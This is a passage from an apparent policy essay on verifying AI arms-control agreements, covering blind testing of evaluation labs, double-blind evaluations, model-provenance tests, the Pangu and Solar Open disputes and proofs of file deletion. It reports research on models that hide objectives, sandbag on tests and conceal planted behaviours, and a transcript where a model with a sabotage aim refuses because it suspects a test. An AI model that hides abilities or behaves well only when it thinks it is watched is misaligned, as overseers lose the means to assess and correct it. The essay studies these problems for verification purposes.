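Control samples can even start a dispute, because critics can use evidence that a laboratory passed a quality check as an argument against its findings. After the 2018 poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, Russia's foreign minister said a laboratory had found traces of BZ, an incapacitating agent, in the samples. PBS's *Watchdog agency chief rejects Russian claim of 2nd nerve agent* reports that the OPCW's Director-General replied that the chemical was a precursor of BZ and came from a control sample that the OPCW's own laboratory had prepared. He added that the designated laboratories had reported this chemical back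 to the OPCW, according to The Trench's *Novichok between opinion and fact*.

A commitment would make such a claim easier to refute. Before the laboratories start, the inspectorate could deposit a hash of the list matching code names to models, with the usual random number added. It would reveal the list once all the verdicts were in, and everyone could confirm that it had not relabelled a model after the deposit.

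### How well have blind auditors done?

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran an exercise in 2025 that resembles a proficiency test. Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in the scoring systems that developers use in training, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then looked for the problem without knowing what it was. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model questions, as an ordinary customer would, and did not find it.

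The result suggests that access matters a great deal, although four teams are too few to show how much. The exercise also used only one model, which had a real problem, so it could not show whether the teams would have wrongly accused the developer of a clean model.

Human teams cannot repeat the exercise once they know the answer, so Anthropic repeated it with AI agents. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent succeeded in 13% of attempts and often failed because it fixed on an early theory. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Tools for reading the model's internal activity and for searching its training data were key to success, which fits the failure of the human team that had neither. But Anthropic had also used this exercise to develop the agents, so they might do worse on a new problem.

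The closest trial of the design with controls comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team of three or four evaluators five models, two of which hid some of their abilities during tests. The other three were clean but had harmless oddities that could raise false alarms. The evaluators also had a weaker model they knew to be clean.

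After 160 person-hours, the evaluators had caught one of the two models that hid abilities, missed the other and wrongly accused all three clean ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models further, they identified the model they had missed, but they still classified only two of the five correctly, which is worse than guessing. To win, they would also have had to support each accusation with evidence that a referee found clear enough, much as the OPCW requires supporting data.

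Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that these results do not give a general error rate, because they come from one team and very few models. The opposing team was also trying hard to fool the evaluators, which makes the exercise more relevant to an arms control dispute. Training on a single correct example did work well, bringing out the full ability of both models that had been hiding it. It sometimes improved the clean models too, so it was better at measuring an ability than at proving that somebody had hidden it. An agreement that limited what a model can do would therefore be easier to enforce than one that banned concealment.

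Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built a larger collection of test models. They planted 14 behaviours in 56 models, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained the models not to admit to them. An AI investigator with ordinary chat access found the planted behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which had a second AI model write varied openings for the tested model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. The investigator could make ten guesses in each run, so these figures overstate how often a laboratory that must give one verdict would succeed.

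Success also depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had planted the behaviour. The average success rate across the tools was 51.3% for the easiest type of model and 22.2% for the hardest. A laboratory that passed a proficiency test with easy controls could therefore look far more reliable than it is. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that behaviours planted this way may be easier to find than ones that emerge in ordinary training.

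### Why two laboratories can make the same mistake

Two chemical laboratories that analyse portions of the same soil differ in their instruments, staff and preparation methods, but two AI laboratories that use the same file, questions and settings might not differ in any way that matters. If the computation is exactly repeatable, the second laboratory will get the same answers word for word. Repeating the test would expose a hardware fault or clerical error at the first laboratory, but if the questions fail to bring out a hidden behaviour once, they will fail again.

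If each laboratory misses a share m of violations, the chance that both miss the same one is

m² + r × m × (1 − m)

where r measures how closely their errors go together, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. With m at 20%, two independent laboratories would both miss 4% of violations. They would miss 12% if r were 0.5, and the full 20% if their errors were identical. The same applies to false alarms. In the earlier example, two accusations from laboratories with identical errors would leave the chance of a violation at 47% instead of raising it to 88%.

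Independence therefore has to come from different methods. Sheshadri and colleagues' results show how much the choice of method can matter.

| Planted behaviour | Found with ordinary chat | Found with an extra tool |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64, with summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program |
| Withholding information to protect animals | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64, with the same summaries |
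| Scepticism about AI regulation | 1 of 16 runs | 8 of 16, with a tool that reads the model's internal activity |

Petri's summaries helped the investigator with one behaviour but hindered it with another, partly because it relied on them and asked fewer questions of its own. In another case, the model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the tools for examining a model's internals helped the investigator find this. A method that made the model write the user's side of the conversation led the investigator to the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version, because the model generated users who worked at Anthropic.

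An inspectorate could have one laboratory question the model, another study its internal activity and another search the training data. Bekiroğlu Ataş describes a similar principle in chemistry, where laboratories combine several kinds of spectrometry to identify a substance reliably. Laboratories that use AI assistants should each use a different one. It would be sensible to repeat one test exactly, to check the handling, and spend the rest of the budget on different approaches.

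### Can the laboratory be prevented from recognising the model?

The IAEA uses code numbers to hide a swipe's origin from the laboratories, and at least two laboratories do the detailed analysis, according to the IAEA's *Detecting nuclear material smaller than a pin*. The particles may still contain hints about the type of plant they came from. A model may reveal its origin more directly, because a laboratory can ask it questions about itself.

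A model can reveal who developed it. It may give the developer's name when asked, have a recognisable style, or know unusually much about one country's institutions. A laboratory with the file can also compare the model's tokeniser, the fixed scheme by which the software splits text into tokens, with those of published models. The name a model gives is easy to change; for example, Sheshadri and colleagues instructed all their models to call themselves PRISM-4, from a fictional company. But LLMmap, a tool for telling models apart, works from a model's answers and does not need it to give its name. In a dispute between two countries with only a few leading developers each, a laboratory could probably guess the maker from the news.

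The inspectorate can still hide which of the three models is in dispute by building both controls from an earlier version of the suspect, so that all three have the same tokeniser and a similar style. The laboratory might then know that K, L and M come from one Chinese developer, but an analyst who wanted to accuse the suspect would have to guess which model it was. This method requires the developer's cooperation, and the controls would need the same protection as the suspect. Planting a behaviour can also leave traces inside a model, which might allow an expert to pick out the violating control.

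The laboratory could also divide the work between two groups. The first would question the models and remove names and other obvious clues from the answers. The second would judge the answers by rules the laboratory had set beforehand.

### Hiding the weights and the questions at the same time

Trask and colleagues' double-blind evaluation keeps the weights from the evaluator and the questions from the developer, but it is not designed to hide who made the model. In the main pilot, Google supplied the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model, and the code that runs it. The questions, which no model had ever processed, came from a reserve set belonging to MLCommons, a consortium that maintains AI benchmarks. They covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI, a non-profit research institute, acted as the evaluator.

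The procedure has seven steps.

1. The developer and the evaluator gather their files and agree to work together.
2. One of them starts an enclave on a cloud server and pays for it. This side can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
3. Each side asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software and checks it before sending anything.
4. If necessary, each side provides a mock version of its model or test, so that the other can write code that fits.
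5. Both sides upload their real files and code over encrypted connections. They may black out secret parts of the code, but a program checks that those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
6. Each side reviews the visible code of the other and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the test and releases the result to whichever side or sides they chose in advance.

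In the pilot, AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the model's answers but did not receive its weights. Google was not supposed to learn the questions. Trask and colleagues publish no scores. The pilot showed that the procedure can run on a commercial model and that two organisations would entrust their secrets to it, but it did not test whether the procedure would protect those secrets from a determined attack. A second pilot used the same model with questions from Singapore's AI safety institute about harmful content in a local context. An earlier trial in 2024, with Anthropic and the British institute, had used only GPT-2 and five rows of test data.

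The evaluators still had to trust Google. An enclave's protection assumes that the cloud company and the chipmaker will not work together against the user, but here the cloud company was also the developer. Google's services signed and verified the attestation. AVERI could not inspect all of the code that ran the model, or have it checked against the approved list, because some of it was proprietary and replacing that part with open components would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knowingly accepted this limit. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly, because the process requires private signing keys.

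These compromises were reasonable for a pilot between willing partners, where a leak would have spoiled some test questions. In an arms control dispute, the inspected party could use uninspected code to recognise the test and give safe answers. A Verifier would have to require a different host and code it could check completely. The pilot also used only one Nvidia H100. Larger models need many connected chips, and Trask and colleagues leave them for future work. They report that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing.

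### Models that recognise a test

Hiding the questions stops the developer from preparing for them, but the model may recognise the test and behave differently. In a transcript published by Anthropic, a model with a hidden aim of sabotage received a suspicious request. It wrote in its reasoning that the request might be a test and that refusing might earn it more freedom later, and then it refused. One transcript does not show how often this happens, but a laboratory that saw only the refusal would have recorded good behaviour.

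Artificial tests are often easy to spot. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured how easy it is to tell Petri's audits of coding models from real use. On their scale, where higher means more realistic, the audits averaged 4.6%, rising to 32.8% when the auditing program could use instructions, tools and code from real deployments. The rate at which the models cheated did not change significantly, which is mildly reassuring. However, the experiment covered only one kind of misconduct, and even the improved audits remained fairly easy to recognise.

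Laboratories could mix some requests recorded from ordinary use into their tests. They should also report any sign that the model treated a request as a possible test, because a "clean" verdict would then deserve less weight.

### Who could do the testing, and who would pay?

Although most OPCW laboratories belong to governments, and many to armed forces, they are credible because they have passed a common test and because the Director-General, not the inspected party, chooses among them. State AI institutes could take a similar role. They are more likely than private firms to have secure premises and staff with security clearance, and the British and Singaporean institutes have already taken part in the experiments above. But in a dispute between the United States and China, neither side would accept the other's institute alone, and China might object to a British one too. A panel could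 include one laboratory from each side and at least one from a country that both accept.

Private evaluators are independent of governments but often depend on developers for access. METR, for example, took no payment for its inquiry at OpenAI but relied on records that OpenAI supplied. Similarly, staff from Google and AVERI wrote *Double Blind Evals* together, so the paper is not an outside assessment of the system it describes.

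On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, each company should have an external auditor or evaluator assess whether its safety controls work. The National Law Review points out that the accord is voluntary and sets no rules on auditors' qualifications, independence or methods. The accord also doesn't require anyone to publish the results. The companies can choose and pay their own auditors, who would have an obvious reason to keep them as clients.

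The new state laws only partly provide for independent examination. In Illinois, the developer will hire its own auditor and can restrict the auditor's notes. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* concludes that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluation and assessment. An auditor who satisfied these rules might do useful work within the United States, but a foreign government would have little reason to accept the findings.

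An international agreement could require developers to pay for testing without letting them choose the laboratory. They would pay a fee to the inspectorate, which would assign laboratories at random from a designated list, so a laboratory could not win future work by pleasing a developer. The agreement would also have to guarantee the laboratory access to the model and let it send its full findings to both sides at once, since an evaluator that needs permission for either is easy to influence.

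The United States and China could begin with the proficiency tests, which require neither side to reveal a secret model. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Siddiqui, McGurk and Mindermann, 2025) argues that research on verification and shared protocols may suit cooperation between rivals because some other areas carry greater risks of spreading dangerous capabilities or sensitive information. Sheshadri and colleagues have published test models built on an American open model, Llama, and a Chinese one, Qwen, and laboratories in both countries could practise on these now. But the answers are public, so a graded test would need new models, perhaps made by a laboratory that does not take part in that round, as is done at the OPCW.

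## Could an accuser plant a file, or the accused keep a hidden copy?

Even if several laboratories agree about what a model can do, the accused state may reply that the model isn't its own. Iran gave a similar reply about the particles at Natanz, and the IAEA could investigate it because the isotopes in uranium reflect how it was enriched. A weights file contains nothing comparable. Anyone can edit its date, name and stated owner, and even the count of training steps in a full checkpoint.

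An accuser could fabricate a plausible training log. It could also take a stolen model, train it briefly to help with weapons, and claim to have found it that way. The accused could hand over every copy of a banned model that inspectors know about and keep another on a hidden drive.

### What an earlier deposit settles

Suppose a developer deposits the hash of a checkpoint in March, and a rival state produces a leaked file in September. If the file has the same hash, the rival cannot have fabricated it. The developer can't deny that the file is the March checkpoint either, since it deposited the hash itself. The two sides can still argue about what the file shows.

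A deposit also exposes tampering. If the rival stole a genuine checkpoint and trained it to give dangerous answers, the altered file's hash will not match the deposited one, and the developer can bring the original to a verification facility for comparison. An honest developer therefore has good reason to deposit the hash of every checkpoint.

This protection does not cover files that nobody deposited. A developer that trains a model in secret will not deposit its hash, so neither a genuine leak from that run nor a complete forgery will match a deposited hash. Trivial changes to a file can also cause a mismatch. If a whistleblower saved the weights in another format or rounded them to make the file smaller, the hash changes completely even though the model behaves almost the same.

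A whistleblower who cannot yet hand over a file safely could at least send the inspectorate its hash. If a dispute began a year later, the hash would show that the file was older than the dispute, but not who had trained the model.

### When somebody steals the signing key

A valid signature shows only that someone used the right private key. In 2010, security researchers found that Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, carried valid signatures from two Taiwanese hardware companies, whose keys the attackers had apparently stolen. A thief with a developer's key could likewise sign a forged training log. A dishonest developer could also disown a genuine log by falsely claiming that its key was stolen.

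Independent timestamps limit both kinds of fraud. Suppose a developer signs a log on 3 March, a timestamping service records it the same day, and the developer reports in June that somebody stole the signing key on 20 May. The signature is still valid because it is older than the theft. A log with a March date but no independent timestamp deserves much less trust, because the thief could have backdated it.

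An agreement could also treat a key's signatures as binding unless its owner reported the key stolen before the dispute began. This might be harsh on a victim who noticed too late, since a careful thief copies the key and leaves the original in place. It would help if deposits did not depend on a single key. If an inspector collects the list of hashes in person and both sides sign a paper copy, a developer who later claims that its key was stolen still has to explain its signature on the paper.

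### Tests of whether one model descends from another

A file without a deposit may still resemble a model whose origin is known. Researchers have developed tests for whether one model was derived from another, mainly for copyright and licensing disputes in which a company suspects that a competitor has retrained its model and renamed it.

The simplest tests compare models' answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that sends a suspect model and its supposed parent the same random prompts and counts how often both choose the same next token. The test then compares the suspect with several unrelated control models in the same way. If the suspect agrees with the supposed parent significantly more often than with any control, the test reports descent. On more than 600 models with up to 4 billion weights, 90–95% of the reported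 relationships were real, and the test found 80–90% of the real ones.

One error in every ten or twenty reports is too many to support an accusation against a government. Nikolić and colleagues also did not test against developers who deliberately disguise a model, and they warn that models trained on similar data may give similar answers. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that two independently trained models can behave more alike than a model and its descendant.

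#### Traces of the order of the training data

Kuditipudi and colleagues therefore look for something that unrelated models should not share. Like Choi and colleagues, they rely on a model's better memory for recent training texts, a pattern that fine-tuning does not usually erase. Their test ranks a sample of n training texts by how likely the suspect model finds them, ranks them again by when the original developer used them, and calculates the rank correlation

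r = 1 − 6 × (d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) ÷ [n × (n² − 1)]

where d is the difference between a text's two ranks. If the original developer shuffled the data at random and the suspect has no connection with that training run, r should be close to zero. With 100,000 texts, a correlation as faint as 0.02 would arise by chance less than once in a billion tests.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tried this on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models with 1 billion to 12 billion weights. In all but six cases, the probability of a correlation that strong arising by chance was about one in 100 million or less. The test also distinguished two Pythia models of the same size trained on different versions of the same dataset.

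This could be useful in an arms control dispute because a developer that commits to its training transcript also commits to the order of its data. A forger who has never seen that order cannot imitate the traces it leaves, but one who stole the transcript along with the weights could. The inspected party would also have to bring its training data to a verification facility for the test.

#### Comparing the weights

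Inspectors who have both sets of weights can compare the models directly. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) starts with the embedding table, which contains a row of numbers for every token. Rearranging the table's columns, along with the matching parts of the other layers, would not change any of the model's answers. Since the arrangement does not affect performance, training changes it little, and a fine-tuned model keeps its parent's arrangement. Two models that started from different random weights have unrelated arrangements.

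The method, called MDIR, finds the rotation that best fits one table to the other and measures how close it is to a simple reordering of the columns. The score, c, can be at most n, the number of columns. Zhang and Goldstein estimate the probability that unrelated models would score so high as

p ≤ n! × e^(−c² ÷ 2)

where n! is the number of possible orders. In one experiment, they threw away the embedding table of a small Qwen model from Alibaba, gave it a new tokeniser and trained it on 12 billion tokens. The table had 896 columns. Early in the training, c was 94.5, too low to mean anything. By the end it was 325.9, which gives a probability of about 1 in 10²⁰⁸⁰⁶.

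They also compared MDIR with four earlier tests on a public benchmark of related and unrelated models.

| Test | Correct verdicts | Related models found when 1% of unrelated ones raise a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 81.2% | 37.4% |
| REEF | 89.2% | 63.4% |
| HuRef | 99.2% | 94.3% |
| PDF | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| MDIR | 100% | 100% |

MDIR's perfect score was reported by its own developers, on a benchmark that did not include deliberate disguises. Zhang and Goldstein also tested one disguise, adding random noise to the embedding table. The noise reduced the models to guessing on a multiple-choice exam before it hid their origin. But they accept that some mathematical disguises, which leave the model's answers unchanged, might escape their method.

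Comparing one file with many candidates also raises the chance of error. If an inspectorate compared a leaked model with 48 unrelated ones, and each comparison had a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 38%. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method that controls the error rate for the whole search. With two true relatives among 50 candidates and a permitted error rate of 5%, the method included both relatives in 96% of trials. It named 2.1 models on average, so it rarely added an unrelated one.

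### Did Huawei's Pangu come from Alibaba's Qwen?

A public dispute in 2025 showed how much such a test can establish without access to training records. According to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*, Huawei released the weights of its Pangu Pro MoE model on 30 June. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), on the code-sharing site GitHub. The paper claimed that Huawei had built Pangu from Qwen-2.5 14B by upcycling, which means enlarging an existing model and training it further.

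The test, listed as PDF in the table above, is easy to run. For each layer, Yoon and colleagues measured how widely the weights varied around their average in four attention matrices, which relate tokens to one another. They plotted this spread from the first layer to the last and calculated how closely the curves for two models matched. For Pangu and Qwen, the correlation ranged from 0.867 to 0.973 across the four matrices and averaged 0.927. Most other pairs among the twelve models tested scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The curves also stayed similar in a model that Alibaba had openly upcycled from a smaller one.

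The accusers also pointed to a copyright notice. zhangxinyue (2025) reports in the Chinese outlet TMTPost that Huawei's published code still contained the line "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". This suggests that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code, but the code that runs a model is separate from its weights, and open-source licences commonly allow such reuse.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on 5 July, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* reports that the lab also said it had trained the model on Huawei's own Ascend chips and had marked and licensed all the open-source components. By then somebody had deleted HonestAGI's analysis from GitHub, though an archived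 copy survived.

The dispute was never publicly resolved. DIGITIMES's *Huawei PanguLM lead exits, reviving model controversy* reports that anonymous posts, apparently from inside Huawei, later alleged further training on competitors' models. No neutral body is known to have examined Pangu's training records, and Zhang and Goldstein list the model as having an "unclear origin".

#### How strong was the evidence?

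Yoon and colleagues reported a high correlation, 0.927, but gave no false-alarm rate, and twelve models are too few to estimate one. Each curve had only a few dozen points, one per layer, and neighbouring layers tend to resemble each other. Two models of similar design might therefore produce similar curves independently.

Later evaluations of the test gave mixed results. Zhang and Goldstein measured 99.6% correct verdicts, but their benchmark contained no upscaled models, which is what HonestAGI accused Pangu of being. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) reports that PDF also gave high scores to models of independent origin. Both results can be true if related models score even higher, but then a high score means little until someone establishes the threshold that separates related models from independent ones. The evidence was strong enough to justify an inspection but too weak for a finding.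 It also could not support HonestAGI's further claim that Huawei's staff probably knew of misconduct.

#### A quicker resolution in South Korea

A similar accusation in January 2026 lasted three days. The head of a South Korean AI company claimed that Solar Open 100B, a model from the Korean developer Upstage, came from a Chinese model, GLM-4.5-Air. He cited a 96.8% similarity between their LayerNorm weights, which rescale the numbers passing between layers. Upstage's chief executive replied that these weights look alike in almost any two models. The accuser apologised the next day and said he had published before cross-checking his claim, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*.

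According to Digital Today, Upstage had also shown its training logs and checkpoints to about 70 people from industry and government, while some 2,000 others watched online. Huawei could have done something similar. In a dispute between governments, though, such a presentation would probably not be enough, because the accused could have prepared the logs for it. Hashes made before the accusation and a re-run of randomly chosen segments would make the records much more convincing.

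### What descent shows about who made a file

A positive result on a test of descent shows that two models share weights or a starting point. The tiny probability of a chance match rules out coincidence but not forgery. Anyone with a copy of the accused's model can train it a little further, and the new model will pass every test of descent because it is a real descendant.

The tests also do not show how much further training took place. In *Who Built This Model?*, pairs of related models scored between 0.997 and 1.000, whether the developer had added instruction tuning or reinforcement learning. The relationship is therefore hard to hide, but scores so close to the maximum hardly distinguish a brief adjustment from a large training run that broke a limit on computing.

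Zhang and Goldstein add that MDIR cannot reconstruct a family tree. If three models are related, it cannot show which two are closest or what their last common ancestor looked like. It also counts two models as related if they began with the same random weights, even if their developers never exchanged a file. But a model trained from new random weights counts as unrelated, even if it was trained on another model's data or answers.

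### Proving that a device has deleted a file

A hash comparison can show that two files are the same, but it can't rule out another copy. Chemical inspectors also have trouble ruling out hidden stocks. In January 2016 the OPCW announced that all the chemical weapons Syria had declared were destroyed, and in April 2017 sarin killed dozens of people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun. Chemical inspectors can at least compare the precursors a state bought with the agents it destroyed, whereas copying a file uses up nothing that an inspector could later find missing.

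Deletion can be proved on a single known device. *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) describes a method for simple devices such as sensors. A verifier sends enough random data to fill the device's whole memory, and the device sends all of it back. If the data matches, the old contents must have been overwritten, because the memory had no room for both. The verifier can then install new software and know that the device holds nothing else, apart from a small program in read-only memory.

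The data must be random because a device could store a regular pattern as a short rule and recreate it on request, leaving space for the old file. Perito and Tsudik also suggest having the device return a short value computed from its memory instead of the whole contents. This saves bandwidth but makes the proof depend on cryptographic assumptions.

The method would be slow but feasible for a model's storage. At 250 megabytes per second, filling a 28-terabyte drive with random data takes about 31 hours, and reading it all back takes another 31. Random checks could replace most of the reading. If a developer hid a 2-terabyte model on the drive, one fourteenth of the random data would not fit, and checking 60 randomly chosen blocks would reveal the gap with a probability of 99%. If the developer spread the same model over 250 drives, only one block in 3,500 would be missing, and the Verifier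 would need about 10,500 checks across all the drives for a 95% chance of finding a missing block.

Three assumptions are harder to satisfy in a data centre than in a sensor.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The Verifier knows how much memory the device has | Solid-state drives keep spare capacity that users cannot normally reach, and somebody may have hidden an extra drive |
| Nobody has modified the hardware | Altered electronics could report a false size or keep a copy |
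| The device gets no outside help | Another machine could store the random data and return it on request |

Later versions of the method guard against outside help by timing the replies, because an answer from a distant helper would arrive too late. Inspectors could also disconnect the drives or watch somebody shred them. None of this helps if the developer has already copied the model to an undeclared drive, because a proof of erasure covers only the device that receives the inspector's random data.

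### What controls on chips and cables add

A hidden copy does nothing until somebody runs it, so inspectors can monitor the chips instead of searching for the file. If a data centre's chips take snapshots of the weights in their memory, running a prohibited model will leave hashes of its weights. These would match the hashes of the banned file if the copy was exact. Even a slight alteration would prevent a match, but the developer would then have to explain an unknown set of weights.

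A hidden copy in use is hard to detect because running a model takes so few chips. A model with a trillion weights, rounded to 4 bits each, takes up 500 gigabytes and fits on four Nvidia H200 chips. A training run above 10²⁵ operations occupies thousands of chips for weeks, so a registry that omits a few dozen chips could catch most illegal training but miss a hidden copy in use.

Network taps make it harder to send the model out of a data centre, but a staff member could still carry it out on a hard drive.

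Nobody can confirm that every copy of a file is gone, so an agreement should probably not rely on a promise to destroy them all. Inspectors could verify a narrower promise that declared sites no longer store the model and registered chips do not run it. A state that kept a copy would still break the spirit of the agreement, but it would struggle to use the copy on a large scale.

### A leaked checkpoint, from accusation to finding

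Suppose an agreement limits each training run to 10²⁵ operations. Verania, an invented state, has declared a model with 200 billion weights, trained on 8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, the training took 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the limit. Its rival, Norland, receives a checkpoint of the same size from an anonymous source. In an attached note, the source claims that Verania secretly continued the training to 20 trillion tokens, which would bring the total to 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations.

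Norland gives the file to the inspectorate, which hashes it in front of both sides so that nobody can swap it later without detection. The custody record covers the file only from this moment, and its earlier history depends on the word of Norland and its source. The inspectorate then compares the hash with those that Verania deposited during training. Verania cannot prevent this comparison, because the inspectorate already has those hashes.

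#### The checkpoint matches a commitment

If the file matches checkpoint 430 of the 500 in the declared run, Norland did not forge it. But Verania reached that checkpoint after about 8.3 × 10²⁴ operations, well within the limit. The note would be wrong, by mistake or on purpose, and the inspectorate would find evidence of a leak but not of a violation.

The case is much more serious if part of the file matches a snapshot that a Veranian chip took after the declared end of training, and the weights differ from those of the declared final model. Verania's own chips then held weights that had been trained further. Verania might still have an innocent explanation, such as a small amount of permitted fine-tuning or a test of a version that a foreign customer had trained. It would have to produce a transcript of the training that led to the weights, and the inspectorate would re-run parts of it.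 If the transcript failed that check or showed the extra 12 trillion tokens, the inspectorate could find a violation.

#### The checkpoint descends from the declared model

If no hash matches, the inspectorate can run a test of descent inside a verification facility. A positive result shows somebody trained a version of Verania's model further. If Verania published the weights, almost anyone could have done this, including Norland. If it kept them secret, the suspects are Verania and anyone who might have stolen them.

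The inspectorate should next check whether the extra training happened, because a forger could fine-tune the model for an hour and write "20 trillion tokens" in the note. A model trained on two and a half times as much data should predict new text measurably better than the declared model. If it doesn't, the accusation is much weaker.

If it does, somebody used about 1.44 × 10²⁵ additional operations. On chips that perform 10¹⁵ operations per second at 40% of their maximum speed, this takes 10 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips for six weeks. The inspectorate can look for a gap of this size in Verania's accounts. It should also check Norland's, because Norland would have had to break the same limit to produce a convincing forgery. A gap in Verania's accounts together with a positive test would be strong evidence of a violation. Without the gap, the inspectorate could say only that the file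 descends from Verania's model and that the inspectorate does not know who trained it further.

#### The checkpoint matches nothing

A file that fails both tests may come from a secret Veranian run that started from new random weights, but it may equally come from a company in a third country or from Norland, so the inspectorate should also compare it with Norland's declared models.

Other clues in the file are weak. The tokeniser might resemble Verania's, or the model might recite sentences from internal Veranian documents, but a forger could copy a tokeniser and train a model on stolen documents. If such a file is as likely to appear when Verania is innocent as when it is guilty, it does not change the odds of a violation. The inspectorate can still use it as a lead, for example by checking whether Verania's registered chips could have supplied the estimated 17 million chip-hours, or slightly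 fewer, that the alleged run would have taken. If this turns up nothing, the inspectorate should find that the file's origin is unknown.

#### Verania refuses access

Verania may refuse to bring its weights or records to the facility, either to hide a violation or as a reasonable precaution. A leaked file is easy to fabricate, and if every accusation forced a developer to open its archive, Norland could use accusations to learn its rival's secrets. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has a safeguard against such abuse, the OPCW's Executive Council can stop a challenge inspection within 12 hours if three-quarters of its members consider the request frivolous or abusive.

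How much a refusal means therefore depends on what the inspectorate asked for. MDIR can begin with the embedding table alone. For a model like Verania's, with 150,000 tokens and 12,000 columns, the table contains 1.8 billion numbers, less than 1% of the weights. Verania could bring it to a jointly guarded room on its own territory, and the only information to leave the room would be the result, "related" or "unrelated". A state that refused to open its whole archive but agreed to this test would have responded fairly to a doubtful accusation.

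If Verania refused even that, the inspectorate still could not find that Verania had exceeded the limit, because nobody would have tested the claim. The inspectorate could find that Verania had failed to cooperate, and treat the declared run as unverified from then on. The other parties would have to decide whether to respond to the refusal, using whatever measures the agreement provides.
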